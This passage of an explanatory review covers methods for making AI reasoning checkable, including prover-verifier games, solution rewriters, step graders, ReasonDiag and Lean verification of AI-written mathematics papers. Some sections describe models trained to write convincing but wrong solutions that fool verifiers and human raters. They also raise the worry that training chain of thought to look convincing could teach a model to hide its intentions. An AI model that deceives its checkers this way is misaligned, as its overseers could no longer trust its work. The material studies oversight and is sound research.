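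The researchers tested the solutions on people by collecting 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution and no scratch paper. Half of the solutions were correct. The contractors became faster and more accurate as the rounds went on. By the last round, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those the model wrote before this training, and the model had become considerably more accurate.

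Kirchner and colleagues call this property legibility, but they measured verifiability, which is how well people can tell right solutions from wrong ones. The training mostly preserved verifiability rather than improving it. The original model had learned from human-written derivations, so its solutions were already easy to judge.

The model also ended up less accurate than one trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that its accuracy improved half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final accuracies of about 60% for this model and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a *legibility tax*.

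The verifier's size mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetition. With one as large as the prover, the verifier stopped getting harder to fool, and the prover became accurate but hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They did not tune the settings for each size, so these sizes might have worked with better settings.

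The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was right. People did not get better at judging the resulting solutions from one round to the next. In a separate test, people caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. Both results come from a pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed, because its 10 participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired.

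Even the later verifiers missed obvious errors. In round 3, one wrong solution scored well despite giving the number of days between November 1 and February 28 as 14. The method also needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tested it only on grade-school mathematics, where 45 seconds is often enough for a person to redo the arithmetic. A reviewer with more time might have gained less from it.

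The game does not require the steps to be faithful, since the reward depends only on the answer and the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues worry that training a model's chain of thought to look convincing could teach the model to hide its intentions. They suggest leaving the chain of thought as it is and training a second model to turn it into a clear justification.

### Solving first and rewriting for the reader

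Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a *solver* only to get answers right, then left it unchanged and trained a *translator* to rewrite its solutions. The translator also has two roles. In one, it must convince the verifier while keeping the solver's answer. In the other, it sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 word problems |
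|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, as in the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but it measures only whether the answer stayed the same. The 22.3% figure probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the tasks, because their version of the original game used smaller models and different training settings than the original did. They also point out that the single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have hurt it as much as the combined reward did. Today's reasoning models can already do this in their traces.

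Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge the rewritten solutions, and one of their examples gives reason to doubt that they could. In the problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the solver has to find the total. After eight rounds, the translator's solution gives 42 for the first day and 3 × 42 = 126 for the second, then states the total as 168 without showing the addition. The deceptive version from the same round has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. To tell which answer is right, a reader has to notice that a step is missing and supply it, which people often fail to do.

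When the solver gives a wrong answer, the translator has to keep it, and in the theoretical version of the game, the translator earns more by making that answer more convincing. Kim and Lee note in their proof that both roles then amount to tricking the verifier. In practice, they reversed the reward, so that a more convincing rewrite of a wrong answer lost more points. But an unconvincing rewrite lost 2 points, while a convincing one could lose at most about 1.7, because they compared only four rewrites at a time on a standardized scale. The translator therefore had little incentive to let a wrong answer look doubtful.

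### Giving the rewriter something new to say

Zhu and colleagues rewrote finished solutions without training a model for the purpose. Rewriting them as numbered steps, in a formal style or more concisely did not reliably help. Their two successful methods gave the rewriter information that was not in the original solution.

The first, *reflect-and-rephrase*, uses other solutions to the same problem. A model compares the original with several alternatives and notes where they disagree. It then rewrites the original with the same answer, marking the doubtful steps. If most of the alternatives to the faulty bakery solution used 108, the rewritten step might read:

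> 2. In the morning it sold three quarters of 144, which appears to be 112, but this should be checked because it may be 108.

The second method, *oracle-rephrase*, uses a fact-checker. The rewriter lists the claims in an explanation, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labels each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. The rewriter then adds a visible note after every claim that failed. Zhu and colleagues did not use the fact-checker on mathematics. The table shows how each method changed v_bal.

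| Solutions by | GSM8K, alternatives | MATH500, alternatives | MMLU, alternatives | MMLU, fact-checker | TruthfulQA, alternatives | TruthfulQA, fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.027 | +0.040 | +0.036 | +0.086 | +0.007 | +0.069 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | +0.048 | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.066 | −0.069 | +0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.083 | +0.061 | +0.006 | +0.045 | −0.027 | +0.026 |

Comparing alternatives raised all six scores in mathematics, and the fact-checker raised all six on factual questions. Most of the gains are smaller than the variation in Tulu's score between tables, but their consistency suggests they are real. In mathematics, the gains came mostly from raters catching more wrong answers. Raters caught 61% of the Tulu GSM8K mistakes that had fooled them before they saw the steps, up from 42%.

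A new style can make a sentence easier to read, but it doesn't help the reader check whether three quarters of 144 is 112. The question and the original solution already contained all the evidence that the answer is wrong, and a rewriter that doesn't recognize the error can only leave that evidence in place or remove it. Alternative solutions add new evidence, because a model that makes a mistake in one calculation will often get it right in another.

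This works less well for facts. A model that has learned something false may repeat it in every attempt. The alternatives then agree, which makes the rewritten explanation look more trustworthy even though only an outside source could supply the correct fact. That would explain the result for Tulu on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw confident wrong answers. Raters caught 42% of the wrong answers they had accepted before seeing an explanation when they were shown the original version, but only about 20% when they were shown the version rewritten after comparison with alternatives.

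The first method requires several solutions to each problem, and anyone who has those could also take the most common answer. The second uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, a checker far stronger than the models it checks, and a user with access to it might prefer to ask it the question directly. Zhu and colleagues call the checker an oracle because they were testing whether outside facts were what readers lacked. The raters in these tests were again models, so it remains unknown whether people would use the notes as effectively.

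Expressing uncertainty without new evidence did not work. The researchers ranked replies by the model's own confidence, measured in three ways, and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. The best choice was usually to rewrite all of the replies or none, and the gain was typically below 0.02. Rewriting only some should have worked best if confidence had tracked accuracy, but the models' confidence often did not indicate which replies were wrong.

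### Measuring steps by their use to another model

Developers who want to train models to write checkable steps need a practical way to measure how checkable the steps are. Roytburg and colleagues propose *transfer utility*. They give a weak model progressively longer opening portions of a stronger model's trace, have it finish the problem each time, and average its accuracy. A trace that spells out its steps should score higher than one that skips them, because it helps the weak model reach the right answer from an earlier point.

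They scored 84,396 traces from 12 open models. More accurate models tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39), but there were large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and ranked 11th by score, while Kimi K2 Thinking tied for third in accuracy and ranked first by score. Longer traces scored higher (a correlation of 0.68), but they take a person more time to read.

A trace could also score well just by stating the answer early. This happened in Cheng and colleagues' experiments when models had to answer AIME problems immediately. Roytburg and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the weak model continue reasoning. When they excluded every part of a trace that already contained the answer, the ranking of models stayed much the same.

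They then tested whether the score predicts how well a weak model can judge a whole trace. It did on competition mathematics, where the weak model was more often correct in flagging a trace as wrong if the trace came from a model with high transfer utility (correlations of 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones). On graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared once they allowed for length, probably because a small model lacks the knowledge to check the facts. Nobody has tested whether the score predicts how well people judge a trace.

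The same test suggests that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. On GPT-OSS-120B's traces, the weak model's F1 score was 0.83 for planted errors and 0.47 for errors GPT-OSS-120B made itself. The natural errors came from harder problems, which accounts for some of the difference.

Some measures with similar names reward a different property. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, define verifiability as the share of questions on which a second model, given the first model's reasoning, reaches the same answer. A wrong answer counts as long as the second model repeats it. If a model wrongly answered 12 to the bakery problem and every model that read its reasoning did the same, it would score 100%. A reviewer who has to catch mistakes would want a low score on wrong answers.

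The two models agreed on about 96% of arithmetic and word problems and about 81% of science and commonsense questions. The second model's prompt included an instruction to use the logic provided, which encouraged agreement. The first model also had to end its reasoning with the answer, so if the second model received that line, it could agree just by copying it.

Aggarwal and colleagues measure harm separately, as the share of right answers that a model abandons after reading reasoning with a deliberate error. On GSM8K, flawed reasoning from Phi-4-reasoning misled other models 77% of the time, compared with 15% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model was told to write flawed reasoning, so the gap may reflect how well it follows that instruction more than how harmful its ordinary mistakes are. Annotators reviewed a sample of the flawed texts, agreed on 925, and judged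 about a quarter of those incoherent.

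## How much of the checking can software do?

Training can make a model's steps easier to check, and software can do part of the checking. A language model can grade each step, a program can link the steps to their premises and test those links, or a proof checker can verify an argument written in a formal language. The format these methods need ranges from text with clear breaks between steps to text that states everything explicitly.

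### Models that grade each step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained a model on people's judgments of individual steps in competition mathematics. The system trained this way solved 78% of the test questions, substantially more than with training on final answers alone, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Lightman's team released 800,000 of these judgments. Few other subjects have a similar dataset, because labelling steps is expensive.

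Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, tried to manage without human labels. Their method marks each step true or false and scores the whole list of marks, v, by how likely a model finds it together with the correct answer:

R(v) = P(v, correct answer | question, steps)

In the faulty bakery solution, marking step 2 false should make 16 a more likely answer than marking every step true. The method changes one mark at a time, keeping changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it. On artificial logic problems, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters marked 94.5% of steps correctly this way, compared with at most 69.2% when the researchers only prompted it. On GSM8K the improvement was smaller, from 69.5% to 75.1%. The search needs the correct answer, which a reviewer doesn't have, so the researchers used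 its results to train a model that marks steps without seeing the answer.

ProcessBench, a common test for graders, contains solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. Its main score combines the share of sound solutions that a grader accepts, c, with the share of flawed solutions in which it locates the first error, e:

F1 = 2ce / (c + e)

*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several models that read each solution in one go. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 98.4% of sound solutions and located the first error in 61.4% of flawed ones. The score combines these two rates, so a grader that accepts everything scores 0, and Qwen2.5 72B scored 75.6. On olympiad problems, it accepted 88.5% of sound solutions and located the first error in 33.7% of flawed ones, for a score of 48.9. This is an older model, and today's strongest would probably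 do better.

A grader can also reject a flawed solution without finding what is wrong with it. Recchia and colleagues tested this on five collections of solutions and arguments that experts had checked. In two of them, the solutions had numbered steps, so the researchers could easily record where each error was. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o classified 70% of solutions correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 75%. But GPT-4o identified the actual error in only 41% of flawed solutions, and Claude in 65%.

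Experts were clearly better than the models in only one subject, Lojban, a constructed language. The task was to judge each sentence of an argument about which of two Lojban sentences was grammatical. An expert had an F1 score of 0.921, and the best model had 0.765. On difficult medical questions, the best model beat a clinician, 0.780 to 0.548. The models date from early 2025, so the gap in Lojban may have closed since then. Even if it hasn't, an ordinary program, the Lojban parser, can determine whether a sentence is grammatical. The researchers used it to confirm their answers.

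Models and experts both did badly at identifying what was wrong with explanations that reached the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues collected explanations that correctly judged whether a computer program worked but contained errors. For 23.6% of these explanations, the best model identified the objection experts had raised, and a second programmer did so for 26.4%. Both rates may be low because programmers disagree about which error matters.

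### Comparing several solutions

Software can also look for wrong answers by comparing several solutions to the same question. Xu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, had older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, answer each question five times. The simplest check counts how many of the answers agree. The researchers added a comparison of the reasoning, using a small language model to estimate whether sentences in different solutions support or contradict each other:

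score = ½ (agreement between answers + agreement between steps)

Both parts range from −1 to 1, and for most questions the method flags an answer if the score is below zero. In one example, a model had to give the nationality of an actor in the film *Hostage for a Day*. Four of the five solutions answered "American", so counting answers did not reveal a problem. But the solutions named different actors, and comparing their steps exposed the conflict.

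Including the reasoning steps raised the F1 score for detecting wrong answers by an average of 5.1 points across 45 combinations of model and dataset. The gain was 9.8 points on one set of multi-step factual questions and 4.2 on GSM8K.

When all five answers agree, the first part of the formula is 1, so no contradiction between the steps can bring the average below zero. On open-ended questions, the method therefore accepts every wrong answer that a model repeats five times.

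The new method also raises new false alarms. On one set of questions, Xu and colleagues found 68 wrong answers that only this method caught, but also 53 right answers that only it flagged. In 7 of the 53, the solutions had reached the same answer by different valid routes.

The method needs a clearly marked final answer but not numbered steps. Almost every model sometimes failed to use the requested wording, and the researchers had to sort out some replies by hand.

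### Linking each step to its premises

Software can turn a solution into a *dependency graph*, which links each step to the earlier steps it uses. A model then checks one link at a time instead of grading the solution as a whole.

Fang and colleagues first tried this on sums arranged in a triangle. They started with a row of four-digit numbers and added each neighbouring pair to make the next row, until one number remained. Half of the triangles contained one wrong digit. With eight starting numbers, which require 28 additions, Qwen2.5 72B had an F1 score of 49.5 when it read the whole triangle and 98.1 when it saw one addition at a time. When it read the whole triangle, its output appeared to check every sum, but it still missed errors. A calculator could check these sums perfectly, so the result matters mainly as evidence that small, isolated checks help.

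Ordinary solutions rarely show the links between steps so clearly, so for ProcessBench, Fang and colleagues treated each paragraph as one unit and had the model check it against all the paragraphs the model had already approved. This method requires only paragraph breaks, and it makes the graph a simple sequence.

| Model and problems | Sound solutions accepted, read whole | Sound solutions accepted, by paragraph | First errors located, read whole | First errors located, by paragraph |
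|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, GSM8K | 98.4% | 98.9% | 61.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, olympiad | 88.5% | 84.0% | 33.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, GSM8K | 96.9% | 92.2% | 66.2% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, olympiad | 90.0% | 64.6% | 30.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, GSM8K | 89.1% | 92.2% | 44.9% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, olympiad | 71.1% | 67.2% | 47.3% | 57.6% |

Checking by paragraph located more errors in every row, but it often raised more false alarms too. Llama wrongly flagged 10% of sound olympiad solutions when it read them whole and 35.4% when it checked them by paragraph. At these rates, if 900 of 1,000 solutions were sound, checking by paragraph would locate 57 first errors instead of 31 but raise about 319 false alarms instead of 90. Fang and colleagues took the figures for whole solutions from a public leaderboard, so some of the difference may come from the prompts.

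Their method also scored higher than Mukherjee and colleagues' method, which shows the checker only a step's premises. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5 32B scored 72.7 with all the earlier paragraphs and 66.5 with only the premises. This seems to conflict with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that irrelevant text distracts a checker, but in ordinary prose a model first has to work out what the premises are, and if it leaves one out, a sound step will look unjustified. Citing the premises in each step, as the last version of the bakery solution does, could prevent this error if the citations are right.

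### Adding a web search and a logic solver

ReasonDiag, the interface described in *When the Chain Breaks*, combines a dependency graph with outside checks. It processes a reasoning trace in five stages:

1. A model splits the trace into sentences and labels what each one does, such as planning, calculating or expressing doubt.
2. It sets aside sentences with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach."
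3. It links each remaining sentence to its premises.
4. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about factual claims.
5. A model translates each inference into formulas, and a program called Z3 tests them. Z3 is a *solver*, which works out whether a set of logical or numerical conditions can all hold at once.

In one example, the question is how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts it from 2025. The subtraction follows from that premise, so it should pass a logic check. The web search should catch the error, because the launch was in 1990. In the faulty bakery solution, the solver would catch the error. Given that the bakery baked 144 rolls, sold three quarters of them and sold 112, it would find that these conditions cannot all be true.

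The researchers tested the system on 13 long traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences. They compared it with asking GPT-5 directly whether each sentence was wrong. *Precision* is the share of flagged sentences that contain errors, and *recall* is the share of errors that the system flags.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.306 | 0.801 | 0.386 |
| Plain prompt | 0.432 | 0.658 | 0.470 |

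ReasonDiag found more errors, but about 70% of its flags were false alarms, and its overall score was lower. On one trace with 154 checkable sentences, it found every error, but only 5% of its flags were right. The false alarms arise partly because the system flags a claim whenever it finds conflicting sources or none at all, and flags an inference for even a small unstated assumption. About 44% of the false alarms occurred because the system misjudged an earlier sentence and then flagged later ones that depended on it.

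The developers chose this balance deliberately, arguing that a missed error forces the user to search the whole trace, while a false alarm requires only one extra check. This argument is reasonable if users can dismiss false alarms quickly, and the interface lets them trace a cluster of flags back to its source. It is less convincing when users must go through dozens of flags to find two real errors.

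The nine experienced users the developers surveyed at the start complained about length as well as backtracking. They said the traces were repetitive and had no summary, and they wanted shorter text that highlighted key assumptions and turning points.

Sixteen people then tried the finished system on two traces and rated it highly, including 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. One mathematics student followed the links back through a 97-step calculation to a subtraction in which the model had failed to borrow from the thousands place. Another user found that the model had given a baseball statistic from memory, added "but I'm not sure", and later treated the statistic as established.

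These interviews show that people liked the system, but not that it helped them judge answers. The researchers did not report how many errors participants found, and nobody read the same traces as plain text for comparison. Participants said that crossing lines made dense graphs unreadable, and one said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Several wanted the system to distinguish missing evidence from contradictory evidence.

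### Proofs that a program can check

ReasonDiag depends on a model to translate each step correctly, whereas a formal proof is already written in a language that a program can check. The most popular choice among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. Its large library, Mathlib, contains results that Lean has already verified. A Lean proof is far stricter than a numbered list, because Lean rejects any step that it cannot derive from what came before.

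Writing formal proofs used to take a lot of specialist work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains that AI now lets mathematicians formally verify their own papers, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model.

The bakery calculation takes one line. The part before ":=" is the statement, and the rest tells Lean how to prove it:

```
example : 6 * 24 - 3 * (6 * 24) / 4 - 20 = 16 := by norm_num
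```

If a model wrote 12 instead of 16, Lean would reject the line. But it would accept this one:

```
example : 3 * (6 * 24) / 4 - 20 = 88 := by norm_num
```

This is the earlier misreading of the question, in which three quarters of the rolls remain instead of being sold. The arithmetic is correct, so Lean accepts it, and a person has to compare the statement with the question to catch the error. Lean also cannot show whether the model calculated 16 or copied it from a note, because a proof establishes soundness, not faithfulness.

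### The October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on that paper's construction.

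About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes. Lean catches the kind of mistake that led to the withdrawals, so an accurate formal version of the argument would have failed. The withdrawals are only weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, because all three resulted from the same mistake and about 55% of all the papers had no code.

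Having Lean code also doesn't mean that Lean has checked the paper's main result. According to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, 290 theorems have Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960. But the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture.

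OpenAI's six papers of December 4, 2026 raise the same issue. They concern spaces with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. A single such space would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepted the central theorem, which states that one exists. The papers also state that there are infinitely many, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the proof of the single counterexample does not cover that.

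### What people still have to check in a formal proof

A reader of AI-written Lean code first has to check that the proof is complete. The keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap, and an extra axiom can assume what needs to be proved. Lean has also had a bug of a kind that can let an invalid proof through. Software can search for gaps and extra axioms, but as of November 12, nobody had systematically run Xena's recommended tests on the October papers.

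The reader then has to check that the formal statement, including every definition it uses, matches the intended one. For example, a theorem about "all intervals" means something different if the definition excludes single-point intervals, the case that caused trouble in one of Lamport's examples. This check is much shorter than checking the proof, but the reader must understand both the mathematics and Lean.

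The written proof may need its own check. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written version of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up with the formal version in Lean. They conclude that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, even if the Lean code proves it differently. But the Lean check then gives no assurance about the written steps, which most people will read instead of the code.

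Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in general, so none can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. The result does not prevent a mathematician from checking a particular statement.

Some mathematicians want more than a verified result. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean but considers this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not feel he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. A reviewer who only has to accept or reject an answer can stop once Lean has accepted a proof of the right statement, but one who wants to understand why it is true still needs steps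 written for people.

### Where there are no formal rules

Most questions outside mathematics and programming have no formal statement to check. In the hiring example, software could compare Ana's and Ben's years of experience with their applications. But a system like ReasonDiag would probably flag Ana's references, because the web contains no evidence about them, and the recommendation itself, because it rests on an unstated judgment that experience matters more than languages. Good and bad recommendations would therefore get much the same flags. ReasonDiag has not been tested by its developers on legal argument or other subjects where people disagree about what counts as an error.

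Training a better grader for such subjects is difficult because experts often disagree about the right labels. For *FindTheFlaws*, pairs of clinicians answered 319 medical questions, most of them chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. The pairs agreed only 61% of the time, and on 97 questions neither clinician chose the official answer. Lawyers who reviewed arguments about contracts and evidence agreed on about 80% of sentences, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance (kappa scores just over 0.5).

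The reviewer also has to look for what is missing, since models often miss omissions. A grader can approve every sentence of a recommendation that never mentions Ben's qualifications. The employer can make this easier by writing down the criteria before asking for a recommendation. Software can then check that the model addressed each criterion for both candidates and followed any stated order of priority, but it cannot decide whether the criteria were right for the job.
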